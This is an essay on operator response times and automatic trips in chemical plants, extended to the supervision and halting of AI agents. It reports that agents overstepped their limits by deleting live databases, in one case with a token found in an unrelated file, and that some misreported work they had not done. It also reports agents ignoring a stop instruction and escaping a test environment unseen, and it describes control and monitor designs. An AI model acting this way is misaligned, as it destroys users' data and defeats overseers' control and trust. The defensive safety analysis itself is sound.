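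The operator must also know what to do. Bridges and colleagues want a troubleshooting guide for each credited alarm, ideally available on the control screen with a single click. Everyone who might be on duty needs training in it, including people who cover for illness and holidays. If the response is to close a valve by hand, someone has to check that an operator is strong enough to turn it.

Bridges and colleagues calculate whether a response deserves tenfold credit by multiplying a very low error rate by factors for lack of practice, shortage of time, fatigue, poor procedures and other conditions. Under their formula, an operator who practises a response once a year and works in ideal conditions fails about 2% of the time. Slight fatigue, which they regard as normal in the industry, doubles this to about 4%. Accurate but badly laid-out procedures then triple it to 13%, which is too high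 for the alarm to receive tenfold credit. Practising twice a year would lower the failure rate to about 9% and restore the credit.

The formula is more precise than the evidence behind it. It adapts a simplified method from the nuclear industry, to which the consultants added their own data and judgement. Its most useful result is probably that the failure rate rises tenfold when the operator has barely enough time. Even the well-rested operator in ideal conditions then fails more than 20% of the time, and so gets no credit.

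### How many minutes are enough?

Chemical and oil companies take their minimum times from industry associations, consultants and their own experience. The times vary because they apply to different tasks and different methods of checking.

| Source | Time | Use |
|---|---|---|
| EEMUA 191, an alarm guide from a British association of equipment users | 20 to 30 minutes | Minimum for an alarm that counts as a safety layer |
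| Bridges and colleagues | More than 5 minutes | Response entirely from the control room |
| Bridges and colleagues | More than 10 minutes | Response that requires work out in the plant |
| Bridges and colleagues | 15 minutes | Below this, expert judgement alone cannot justify the credit |
| Three companies in their study | 10, 15 or 30 minutes | Limits for 12 particular alarm responses |

Bridges and colleagues also prefer the operator's limit to be at most half the process safety time. This leaves room for error, and for other protection to work if the operator fails. In the 40-minute example, the limit would be 20 minutes, and an operator who needs 15 would meet it.

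Their five-minute minimum is too short for any response unless a plant uses drills to show that its operators are faster. Without that evidence, their method allows five minutes for the decision alone, even in a simple unit with an unmistakable alarm, and detection and action take more time. For a complex unit, the method allows ten minutes for the decision. It gives no credit for a response to an unfamiliar fault that the operator would have to work out from scratch.

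Chemical engineers took the ten minutes for a decision from nuclear power. Bridges and colleagues trace the figure to Swain's 1983 handbook, which they read as giving control room operators a 90% chance of a correct diagnosis within ten minutes and a 99% chance within 40. The handbook's time curve was speculative. Bridges and colleagues say that in practice the decision normally takes less than a minute for the kind of alarm a plant would credit, so the ten minutes are mainly a safety margin.

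### When 40 minutes become five

Now suppose a more powerful pump fills the same vessel eight times as fast. The liquid rises from one level to the next in an eighth of the time, but the operator and the shutdown valve are no quicker.

| | Slow filling | Fast filling |
|---|---|---|
| Process safety time | 40 minutes | 5 minutes |
| From the alarm to the trip's set point | 28 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
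| Time the operator needs | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| From the trip's set point to the overflow | 4 minutes | 30 seconds |
| Time the trip needs | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| Risk reduction from the alarm | 10 | None |
| Risk reduction required of the trip | 100 | 1,000 |

The operator now has less than a quarter of the time the response requires. The alarm may be useful as a warning, but the designer can't count it as a safeguard. The trip also fails at its present setting, because the vessel overflows 30 seconds before the shutdown valve finishes closing. If the designer lowers the set point so that the level reaches it after three minutes, the trip has two minutes to act and needs only one. But the lower setting is closer to the normal level, so ordinary fluctuations will cause more spurious trips.

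Real processes often move too fast for an alarm. Akintoye and Harrow simulated three upsets in a plant that makes para-xylene, a raw material for plastics: overheated gas leaving a compressor, rising pressure in a distillation column and falling liquid in the bottom of the column. In all three, the process safety time was well below the 20 to 30 minutes recommended for a safety alarm. They concluded that an alarm would not be an effective protection layer in any of them.

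Instead of buying a better trip, a designer may be able to give the operator more time to respond by using a larger vessel, a smaller pump or a lower alarm setting.

### How much credit does an alarm deserve?

British guidance divides credited alarms into two classes. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* tells inspectors to expect extra documentation, training, maintenance and testing for any alarm that protects against a major accident. If the owner claims that the alarm reduces risk by a factor of up to ten, it is a "low integrity" safety function. Above ten, HSE treats the entire response, including the operator, as a safety instrumented system and expects it to meet BS EN 61511.

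The claim covers the sensor, the alarm, the person and the valve or pump that the person operates. If the operator fails one time in ten, better equipment cannot reduce the risk more than tenfold. For a hundredfold reduction, all the parts together would have to fail less than once in 100 demands. HSE does not say how reliable an operator is, and warns that methods for estimating human error need to be used by experts.

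Companies disagree about how much risk reduction to credit to an alarm. *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013) surveyed more than 200 safety practitioners and found that some companies gave alarms no credit while others allowed a factor of up to 100. Stauffer's *Industry Benchmark Survey on Alarms as Safeguards and Independent Protection Layers (IPLs)* reported that 10% of respondents took no credit, about 35% took a factor below ten and 43% took exactly ten. The remaining 12% or so presumably includes those who claimed more. In the vessel example, a company that gives the alarm no credit would need a trip that reduces risk a thousandfold, while one that allows a factor of 100 would need only a tenfold reduction from the trip.

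The common tenfold credit for an operator's response to an alarm has some support, but a hundredfold credit looks hard to justify. Bridges and colleagues put the practical limit for diagnosing and responding to a critical alarm at about one failure in ten, or a little better. The tool in *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies* tests whether a response deserves one tenfold credit, but does not cover the two needed for a hundredfold claim. Stauffer, Sands and Strobhar (2017), in *Plug the Holes in the Swiss Cheese Model*, do not count an alarm as a protection layer if it fails more than 10% of the time.

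Drills at three companies, in the United States, Canada and Malaysia, provide some direct evidence of how quickly operators respond to alarms. Supervisors or engineers handed operators a card describing an alarm, usually with little warning, and timed the response. Bridges and colleagues list 98 drills covering 12 alarm responses. Every operator took the correct action in time, and the average time for each of the 12 responses was between 2.2 and 7 minutes.

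This is encouraging, although most of the individual samples were small. Five drills without a failure are consistent with a true failure rate as high as 45%, at the 95% confidence level. A company would need 29 successes in a row to show that one response fails less than 10% of the time. If all 98 drills are comparable, as the companies believed, the upper limit falls to about 3%. But each drill began when someone handed the operator a card, so the drills did not test whether operators would notice the alarm.

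### The alarm flood at Milford Haven

Operators had serious trouble noticing the important alarm at Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994. HSE published its investigation report in 1997. An electrical storm that morning started a fire in one unit and upset several others. The operators kept one large unit running. In that unit, a vessel's outlet valve had stuck shut, although the control system showed it as open, and liquid kept flowing into the vessel.

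The vessel's relief valves opened and sent liquid towards the flare. The drum meant to catch the liquid before the flare overfilled, and a corroded pipe beyond the drum broke. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, roughly five hours after the storm first upset the plant. The explosion injured 26 people.

In the last 11 minutes, the two operators had to deal with 275 alarms, one every 2.4 seconds. If they had split the alarms equally and spent five seconds on each, reading alone would have taken more than 11 minutes. Engineers call this an alarm flood. Too many of the alarms had a high priority, and the control screens had no overview showing that more liquid was entering the vessel than leaving it.

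Five hours would satisfy any minimum response time in the industry, but the operators lacked a clear sign of what was wrong, and additional alarms made it harder to find one. A flood of alarms also undermines the calculations in layer of protection analysis. One upset can trigger hundreds of alarms, and an analyst who assesses each response separately may assume that the operator has nothing else to do. HSE recommended limiting alarms to the number an operator can effectively monitor, and said the ultimate safety of a plant should not depend on the response to a control system alarm.

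Alarm floods are still a problem. The US Chemical Safety Board's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024) lists an alarm flood among the safety issues in a September 2022 fire in Ohio. The refinery's hazard studies had identified the danger of overflow. But according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *US Chemical Safety Board issues final report into fatal 2022 fire* (2024), the refinery's safety instrumented systems and relief valves did not stop liquid from overflowing into the fuel gas system. Naphtha, a flammable liquid, escaped and formed a vapour cloud.

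### The overfill at Buncefield

At the Buncefield fuel depot north of London, the operators received no alarm. On the evening of 10 December 2005, a pipeline began delivering petrol into Tank 912, which could hold six million litres. The tank had a gauge with three high-level alarms, and a separate switch that was supposed to sound a final alarm and close the inlet valves. The COMAH Competent Authority's official account, *Buncefield* (HSE and the Environment Agency, 2011), gives the following sequence.

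| Time on 11 December | What happened |
|---|---|
| 03:05 | The gauge stuck while the tank kept filling |
| 05:37 | Petrol began to spill from vents in the roof |
| 06:01 | Someone pressed the fire alarm, and the vapour cloud exploded almost immediately |

More than 250,000 litres escaped. The explosion injured over 40 people, and the fire burned for five days. Nobody died, partly because the neighbouring industrial estate was quiet early on a Sunday.

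The tank took 152 minutes to overflow after the gauge stuck, which would normally be ample time to stop a delivery. But all three alarms used the reading from the stuck gauge, so none of them sounded. The time available to operators is counted from the first indication of danger, and they had no indication before the tank overflowed.

The supervisors also used the alarms for normal control. They relied on them to decide when to stop filling, and sometimes let the level pass the first or second alarm when storage space was short. An analyst who credited the alarm response as a separate protection layer would have counted the same activity twice.

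The automatic switch failed because of a missing padlock. A technician tested the switch by raising a lever, and the padlock was meant to hold it level afterwards. If the lever dropped, the switch could not detect a full tank. The installers thought the padlock was meant to prevent tampering and did not fit it. A routine test could therefore leave the switch disabled, even though it had just appeared to work.

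A manual response would have been difficult even with a working alarm. The depot's staff did not control the pipeline that was filling Tank 912, and their main way to stop it was to telephone another terminal. Nobody had ever connected the emergency stop button on the control screen, and several supervisors did not know that. With overtime, they sometimes worked 84 hours a week. On the scale Bridges and colleagues use, anyone who works more than 80 hours is unfit for duty and 20 times as likely to make a mistake.

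The gauge had stuck 14 times in just over three months, or about 50 times a year. If only one in ten of these failures could have led to an overflow, the initiating event would still occur five times a year, compared with once in ten years in the vessel example. Even with the full thousandfold reduction, the tank would overflow about once in 200 years. An analyst who took the gauge's failure rate from a handbook would have missed this. The depot's manager did not know how often the gauge had failed because staff had not recorded the faults properly.

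The Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board's *Recommendations on the design and operation of fuel storage sites* (2007) called for high-integrity systems to prevent such spills. The Board wanted the supply to an overfull tank to stop automatically, by means "fully independent of the tank gauging system" (quoted in Process Engineering's *Buncefield board demands major safety changes*). It also wanted the receiving site to be able to stop a delivery without relying on someone elsewhere. The Competent Authority endorsed an earlier lesson from a refinery explosion in Texas City, that protection systems should not rely on an operator's response to an alarm.

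Buncefield already had an automatic trip, so requiring one is not enough. The trip also needs separate sensors, tests that leave it working, and managers who find out when it is broken. The investigators still have a strong case for automation. A tank overfill is easy to detect and closing the inlet is nearly always the right response, so an operator adds little to the decision.

### Compared with the nuclear period

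The two industries can reach different answers about the same equipment. In the 40-minute example, the alarm sounds at minute 8, so current British nuclear guidance would not credit the operator before minute 38. The four-minute action would finish after the vessel overflowed. The European nuclear rule starts the clock at the fault, so the operator could begin at minute 30 and finish at minute 34, before the trip. A chemical company following Bridges and colleagues would credit the operator from the start, but only with a tenfold reduction.

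After the first half hour, nuclear design rules can give the operator more credit than layer of protection analysis does. Once an action has passed the time and reliability checks, the analysis of a design basis event assumes the operator completes it. Layer of protection analysis still assumes that the operator will sometimes fail. Even if the vessel took ten hours to overflow, most chemical companies would credit the alarm with reducing the risk by a factor of ten at most. Nuclear risk analysis also allows for operator failure.

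Case-by-case analysis suits an industry whose hazards can take anywhere from seconds to hours to develop. It allows a company to leave slow, simple responses to people and spend its money on automating fast or confusing ones. It also requires many more judgements, each of which can be mistaken or made to suit the company. The Process Safety Leadership Group reports that an HSE review of a sample of these analyses found that they did not identify every cause of a tank overflow, and so may have underestimated how often the protection would have to work. A designer who needs another factor of ten in risk reduction may also be tempted to claim it for an existing alarm.

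A fixed period would not prevent all of these errors, and it would have made no difference to a disabled switch. But it keeps designers from counting on an operator in the first minutes, when the estimates are least certain. The Buncefield investigators effectively adopted a stricter version for large petrol tanks, requiring an automatic shutdown however long the tank takes to fill.

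## How fast do AI agents cause harm, and how fast do people stop them?

Water takes time to boil away and a tank takes time to fill, so plant operators often have at least a few minutes to act. An AI agent connected to a company's live systems can do serious damage with one command, which may take only seconds to run. As in a plant, a supervisor can prevent the damage only if the time available is longer than the time required.

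### Two fast deletions

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the live database of PocketOS, which makes booking-management software for car rental companies. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

Crane, the founder of PocketOS, published his own account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He wrote that the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a problem with its login details. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. Asked why, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. Railway's system did not require confirmation. It also kept the volume's backups on the volume itself, so the same command deleted them.

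Crane had no warning before the deletion, so he had no time to stop it. Even someone watching the screen would have had at most nine seconds. The command identified the volume only by a string of characters, and Crane did not know that the token, which he had created to manage web addresses, could delete anything. To see the danger, he would have had to look up both the volume and the token's permissions, which would probably have taken minutes.

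The repair took days. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. Rental companies had no record of customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Railway eventually recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). The permanent loss was therefore much smaller than Crane had feared, although his customers still spent a weekend without their records. Railway also extended its policy of delaying deletions for 48 hours. Like a larger tank at a nuclear plant, the delay gives people more time to act. They have two days to cancel a wrong command, even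 though the agent can still send it in an instant.

The evidence for the second case is weaker. In September 2026, TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* reported a developer's claim that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The developer had posted the story on Reddit and later removed it.

If the figures are right, the agent deleted about 470 files a second. If the developer had noticed after ten seconds, taken another 20 to understand what was happening and decide to intervene, and then stopped the deletion at once, the agent would already have deleted about 14,000 files, but about 70% would have been saved. This would be an excellent response by the standards of a control room, where trained crews often took longer than 30 seconds to begin a practised action, but it would have saved nothing at PocketOS.

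These two cases show how little time a supervisor may have. They became news because they were sudden and destructive, so they don't indicate how often agents fail this way.

### What a 35-second halt leaves out

Before a person can stop an agent, someone has to notice a problem, understand it and decide to intervene. The halt time begins only after that decision and ends when the agent's actions stop taking effect.

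OpenAI's *Control Room* gives a time for part of this last step. It describes a central system that tracks the model jobs running on the company's research computers and stops a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI's November 2026 account of its safeguards, gives the same figure. If the system goes down, the models' output stops too, much as control rods fall into a reactor when their magnets lose power.

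The 35 seconds do not include the time people need to notice a problem and decide what to do. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) gives the company's targets for those steps.

| Step | Time allowed | Clock starts when |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 30 minutes | Automated monitoring first picks up the activity |
| Understanding and deciding | 30 minutes | Staff receive a highest-priority alert |
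| Stopping the model's output | 35 seconds | Someone decides to intervene |

If every step took as long as these figures allow, the model would keep running for just over an hour, and the halt would take about 1% of that time. The real total could be much shorter, since the first two figures are upper limits and staff may recognise an obvious problem at once. It could also be longer, because the first period starts only when the monitoring detects something. The figures apply to OpenAI's research systems, not to agents that its customers run.

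To shorten the decision, OpenAI expects staff to pause the job unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the burden of proof for reactor operators, who may hesitate over an expensive shutdown because they feel they must first be sure it is necessary. Later OpenAI guidelines add an automatic pause if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, according to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*.

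Even a very fast halt may come too late, because stopping a model's output does not cancel a command it has already sent. At PocketOS, the agent sent a single request, and Railway's computers then deleted the database. If someone had ordered a halt as the agent sent the request, and the halt had taken 35 seconds to take effect, the database would already have been gone for 26 seconds.

A developer watching an agent on a laptop can usually interrupt it with a keystroke in much less than 35 seconds. Typing an instruction to stop is less reliable because the agent has to obey it. Crane mentions a case from December 2025 in which a Cursor user told the agent not to run anything. The agent acknowledged the instruction and then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team attributed this to a bug.

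### How well do people notice an agent's mistakes?

When a user can stop an agent with one keystroke, nearly all of the response time is spent noticing and understanding the problem. Many users are not watching at all. For *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a technology company to try an agent that uses a web browser. Eight of them wanted to leave it running while they did something else. A user who leaves for 20 minutes may not notice even an obvious mistake until they return.

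Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that agents produce intermediate steps faster than people can meaningfully review them. If an agent waits for approval before each important action, the person has as long as they need to review it. But people who receive many requests tend to stop reading them carefully, which is known as approval fatigue.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people catch an agent's mistakes when nothing draws attention to them. Thirty-six people who knew Python each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In another two, it contained a defect that made an automatic check fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the other two, it contained a silent defect, meaning the code broke one of the written requirements but passed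 the check.

The participants knew the check covered only basic functions. They could read the code, run it with their own examples and question the agent, and they had no deadline for catching the defect before it caused damage. Even so, they found and fixed the silent defect in only 28 of 71 tasks (39%).

They also judged their own success poorly. They rated their confidence at four or five out of five in 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect, and their average confidence was only slightly higher in tasks where they fixed it. A supervisor's assurance that an agent's work looks fine is therefore weak evidence that it is.

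These reviewers would earn no credit as a layer of protection under the chemical industry's standards. A layer credited with reducing risk tenfold may fail at most one time in ten, and the reviewers failed six times in ten. Even the seven advanced programmers among them failed more than four times in ten. The comparison is a little unfair to the reviewers, because an operator responding to an alarm already knows that something is wrong. The silent defects were more like the stuck gauge at Buncefield, which set off no alarm.

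Participants who often handed multi-step tasks to AI agents were no better at finding defects than those who rarely did, although skill in Python made a difference. After participants saw the results of their first three tasks, their success rate rose from 28% in the first half of the session to 51% in the second, but their confidence hardly changed.

A recent failure also seemed to make people more careful, though perhaps not for long. When a silent defect came directly after a task with a visible failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one task with correct code came in between, they fixed it in one of 11. The samples are small, and some tasks were much harder than others, but the difference remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for difficulty. If this result holds up, people supervising an agent that usually works well will tend to be inattentive when it fails.

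Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. The first figure gives a rough idea of how long careful supervision takes for a task involving a single function. The difference doesn't show that another five minutes would have helped the participants who missed the defect, since repairing it also takes time. Even if half of the 10.8 minutes went on other work, a successful review and repair took about 36 times as long as the deletion at PocketOS.

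Better displays may save time without making people more accurate. In another experiment, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave 12 people a new interface that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The participants found errors faster than with the old interface, but their overall accuracy was not meaningfully better, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right.

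An agent's log can also mislead. One participant in the first study asked the agent to order food and read in the log that it had added three items to the basket, but the browser showed only two. The relief valve's indicator light at Three Mile Island was similarly misleading.

Both studies measured how well people review an agent's work. Interrupting an agent mid-task is harder in one respect, because the person has to reach the same judgement before the agent's next harmful action.

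### Twelve hundred incidents

Experiments can show why supervisors miss problems, but learning what happens when AI systems cause harm in ordinary use takes records of real incidents. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. Perez, a law professor, had two AI models from rival companies independently classify 1,400 incidents, using definitions fixed in advance. For each one, the models recorded whether AI was central to the harm, what had stopped the system, and whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez resolved their disagreements under written rules and personally decided those that involved agents or physical harm.

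That left 1,213 incidents in which AI was central. In 972 of them, or about 80%, nothing stopped the system. Perez counted a system as agentic if it pursued a goal over several steps and acted on the world with limited supervision, which includes self-driving cars and patrol robots as well as software. The table combines Perez's results, and its first two figures for agentic systems are calculated from the published percentages.

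| Outcome | All incidents | Agentic systems |
|---|---|---|
| Something stopped the system | 241 (20%) | 38 (32%) |
| A stop was available, but nobody used it | 340 (28%) | 47 (39%) |
| Nobody had the legal or institutional authority to stop it | 506 (42%) | 5 (4%) |
| The technical means to stop it did not exist | 126 (10%) | 30 (25%) |
| Total | 1,213 | 120 |

In 30 of the 35 cases where an agentic system had no available stop, the missing element was technical. For other systems, it was usually legal authority. This supports the view that designers need to build better ways of stopping agents, although only six of the 30 cases involved software agents. Fifteen involved vehicles and eight involved robots, including a security robot in a shopping mall that ran into a small child because it could not recognise the hazard in time.

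In more than half of the agentic incidents that nothing stopped, somebody could have stopped the system and did not (second row of the table). These people may have missed the problem, noticed it too late or decided against acting, and the classification does not separate these explanations. It also counts a legal power as an available stop, so the 47 cases in this row did not necessarily all involve someone with a stop control at hand.

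Only 32 of the 241 successful stops came from a technical device that intervened while the system was running. Most of the rest were decisions by companies, regulators or courts, so the total doesn't show that people can act quickly either. One of these stops was Microsoft's withdrawal of its chatbot Tay in 2016, within a day of its first racist messages. That was fast for a company, but a day is far too slow to stop an agent that is damaging a database.

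The percentages depend on difficult judgements. The two models' judgements of what had stopped the system matched in about 80% of incidents, but their judgements of whether a stop was feasible matched in only about 60%. Their judgements of a system's autonomy were even less consistent, so the column for agentic systems is less reliable than the other column.

The database also contains only what people chose to report. When a developer notices a bad command and cancels it, usually nobody reports it, so the share of incidents without a stop is probably higher in the database than in everyday use. Visible, dramatic failures are also more likely to be reported than quiet ones. Half of the incidents date from 2024 or earlier, before coding agents were common, and the data end in May 2026. The 80% figure therefore describes reported harms and would be a poor estimate of the chance that a supervisor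 fails to stop an agent today.

### Errors that build slowly

Many failures take much longer than nine seconds. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner" instead of looking for Alex's account. It then sent its question to someone else and waited for a reply through 81 more turns. The run ended after 22 minutes with the task undone and the account still under the wrong name.

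Anyone who knew the task and looked at the screen during those 22 minutes could have corrected the agent. The same is probably true of many long tasks. Wang and colleagues used an AI model to trace the origin of the error in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In the median run, the error entered after 18% of the steps. The median gap between the error and the visible failure was 67% of the run.

In a two-hour task with evenly paced steps, the agent would typically make its mistake after about 22 minutes, and the failure would appear some 80 minutes later. That gap is long enough for the slowest control room crew, and for a reviewer who needs ten minutes to check the work, but only if they have some reason to look. Slow activity can go unseen for a long time. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that agents at OpenAI that left their test environment had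 been working together for months without the staff's knowledge.

In 72% of the failed runs, some message or result contradicted the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. A person reading the same material might do better, especially if they hadn't been following the run. But in most of these runs, agents were trying to answer research questions, so failure usually meant a wrong answer. An agent changing customer records may do damage at every step between the mistake and its discovery, so the 80 minutes would give a person time to limit the harm but not to prevent it.

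A person can also correct the plan or rules an agent is following, which an automatic restart cannot do. Wang and colleagues judged that returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 others the fault lay in the plan or rules, and a restarted agent would have repeated it. In a task lasting hours, a supervisor may have time to make the correction those runs needed.

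## What would an automatic trip and a safe state be for an AI agent?

When an agent can destroy a database in nine seconds, a person can't prevent the loss, so any protection has to be automatic. A designer can build the three parts of a plant's safety instrumented system around an agent.

| Part | Fuel tank | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | A switch near the top of the tank | A program that records each command the agent sends and what the command changes |
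| Logic | Has the fuel reached the switch? | Does this command, or the running total, exceed a fixed limit? |
| Final device | A valve that closes the inlet | A gateway that refuses the command, a service that cancels the agent's access tokens, or a firewall that cuts off its network |

An automatic trip for an agent has to check a deletion command before it takes effect, because a deletion gives no warning. A tank fills gradually, so a switch can detect trouble before any fuel spills. At PocketOS, the car rental software company, cancelling the agent's token a second after the request would not have saved any data. A gateway between the agent and the hosting provider could have blocked the request because the volume named in it held live data.

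### Keeping the trip out of the agent's reach

An agent can defeat the trip, intentionally or not, if it can edit the log, raise the limits or send its commands by another route. The log, the limits and the command route therefore all have to be outside its control.

The sensor must record what happened, not what the agent reports. Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues (2026) describe APEXA, an agent that analyses X-ray data at the Advanced Photon Source, a research facility at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. When they asked leading AI models to compare two calibrations, the models sometimes returned a full report, including file sizes, for commands that had never run. APEXA now presents a result only if its own code has confirmed that a tool ran.

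APEXA can also move the motors that position equipment in the X-ray beam, and Tripathi and colleagues used this to test where the logic should be. Before any motor command goes out, the server runs five fixed checks:

- whether the target position is within the allowed range
- whether the motor has reached a limit switch
- whether the move covers more than half of the motor's travel
- whether the speed is within bounds
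- whether a continuous movement would last too long.

The test used 50 scenarios designed to provoke a dangerous command, such as an instruction to ignore all limits, and ran each with four models. With the checks in place, none of the 200 trials produced an unsafe command. When the same rules were only part of the model's instructions, 15 trials did (7.5%). Nine of those 15 commands were for moves that were too large, and four were for positions out of range. A line of code can catch either error by comparing two numbers.

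Fixed code blocks every command its rules cover, so the zero result is unsurprising, and more trials would not have changed it. The remaining risk is a dangerous command that none of the five rules covers.

The final device needs the same independence. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested the pause, cancel and timeout functions of six widely used open-source frameworks for running agents. In every framework, at least one action could still take effect after a stop. Khan then put a separate gate between the agent and the outside world, which blocked every violation in the tests and let legitimate actions through. The gate works only if every action must pass through it.

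The checks should also not depend on the agent's own model, since a second copy may share the first one's mistake. Nuclear designers worry about the same problem, which they call common-cause failure, when protection channels run identical software. The design in *Parallax* (2026) sends doubtful actions to a different model, which receives only the action and its contents, so a persuasive but wrong explanation in the agent's conversation can't influence it. By default the system allows 100 such reviews a day and then relies on its simpler checks, so on a busy day doubtful actions could get through unless those checks refuse them.

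Engineers have long divided work in a similar way with the Simplex architecture, in which a simple, verified safety controller can override a more capable but unverified one. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) treats its use with language models as an open problem, because the models fail through faulty reasoning rather than broken hardware or explicit logic errors. The override is easy to copy, but a controller that must recognise every kind of bad decision is much harder to verify.

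### The same command can be safe or unsafe

Another weakness of a checker that reads only the command is that the same words can be safe in one situation and dangerous in another. *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman, 2026) gives the example of an operator who types "set machine speed to 100 RPM". The command is acceptable when the light beam guarding the machine is clear, but dangerous when someone is standing in it.

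They built 15 such pairs from the rules for a filling station, a mixing tank and a safety door, and asked four language models whether to allow each command. A model got credit for a pair only if it judged both halves correctly.

| Model | Pairs correct from the command and rules | Pairs correct with the machine's state added |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 0 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
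| Mistral 7B | 0 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

The single success without the machine's state was luck, because the model gave different answers to identical questions. A program that applied the rules directly got all 15 pairs right, but those rules also defined the correct answers, so this shows only that the inputs were sufficient to determine them. The models are small by current standards, and a leading model would probably do better in the last column. No model could do reliably well in the middle column, because the text does not contain the answer.

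Taukoor and colleagues also tried two ready-made safety filters that read only text. One flagged none of the 28 commands whose danger depended on the machine's state. The other flagged 12 of them but also 26 of 49 harmless commands.

The PocketOS deletion was a state-dependent command of this kind. Deleting a volume is routine if it holds test data, but disastrous if it holds live bookings and their only recent backups. A reviewer that receives only the action, as in *Parallax*, would also need information about what the volume holds. That information should come from the hosting provider's records, because the agent was wrong about the volume. The gateway must also make sure that nothing relevant changes between the check and the deletion.

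Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that one check can never be enough, because the necessary information becomes available at different times. In a payment run, the company's policy shows in advance whether the agent may pay suppliers at all. The accounts show just before each payment whether the invoice is still unpaid, and only a running total shows whether the batch as a whole has gone wrong. One program could make all three checks, but it would have to make them at three separate times. The paper supports its claim with an argument, not an experiment.

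### Choosing what should trip the agent

A useful trip condition is one that a simple program can measure and that normal work rarely meets.

| Trip condition | Measurement | Cause of a missed trip | Cause of a false trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too many deletions | Files or records removed per minute | One command removes everything | Routine clearing of temporary files |
| Too much spending | Money committed so far, plus the next purchase | Costs reach the count late, or each agent has its own limit | A legitimate burst of orders |
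| Access to live systems | Target of each request and the permissions of its token | A live system labelled as a test system | An approved software release |
| Loss of monitoring | Regular signal from the monitoring program | The program runs but reads old data | A brief network fault |

The agent that reportedly wiped a developer's live project was deleting about 470 files a second. A limit of 100 deletions a minute would have tripped after about a fifth of a second, provided the system checked each file before removing it. A limit on the number of commands might not have tripped. At PocketOS a single command did the damage, so the limit has to count what a command would remove. Such a limit could also trip on harmless work, since cleaning up after a software build may remove 20,000 temporary files. A designer can exempt the temporary folder, but anything valuable left there loses its protection.

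Spending is easier to measure. *SPOQ* (2026), which describes a system for coordinating coding agents, mentions one runaway agent that used about $15 of computing before anyone detected it, and estimates that ten or more could waste over $100 an hour. It recommends a warning at 80% of the budget, slower operation at 90% and a halt at 100%. The cost limit in *Persistent Billable State* (2026) stops later calls to the model but can't recover the cost of the call that crossed the limit. If an agent with a $10 limit has spent $9 and its next call costs $4, the total is $13. To prevent this, the trip has to add the highest possible cost of each call to the total before allowing the call.

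Limits on individual agents can also fail when many agents act at once. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulated 50 purchasing agents at a company willing to risk losing $250,000. Each agent was allowed to place orders of up to $50,000. When a price alert prompted them all to buy, every order was within its agent's limit, but the average exposure was 2.4 times what the company would accept. With 1,000 agents, it was 48 times.

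Mohammadi compared two ways of limiting total losses. The first was a circuit breaker that halted all the agents once their observed losses reached the limit. Losses ended at 1.03 times the limit if the breaker received the figures immediately, and at 2.2 times if they arrived 50 steps late in a run of 1,000. The second was a shared account that reserved a cautious estimate of the possible loss before each order. A typical $15,000 order reserved $7,800, so the account would reject the thirty-third such order. This kept the company within its limit in all 300 runs, but it allowed only 14% of the orders in the burst, and some of the rejected orders may have been good purchases. Mohammadi found that the company could still exceed its limit if the loss estimates were wrong.

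The simplest way to protect live systems is to give the agent no token that works on them, so that any attempt to access them causes a trip. This requires someone to know what each token can do, and the founder of PocketOS did not know this.

Loss of monitoring should have its own trip because the other trip conditions depend on the sensors. A monitoring program can send a signal every second, and the gateway can refuse further commands when the signal stops. But the signal may continue while the program reads an old log, much as the gauge at Buncefield kept showing a level after it had stuck. Operators could detect this by sending a harmless test command that the monitor should flag. If the gateway waits 30 seconds before tripping, to allow for network faults, an agent has time for three deletions like the one at PocketOS. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses about 20% as much computing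 as the model activity it monitors, so companies may be tempted to run some agents without it.

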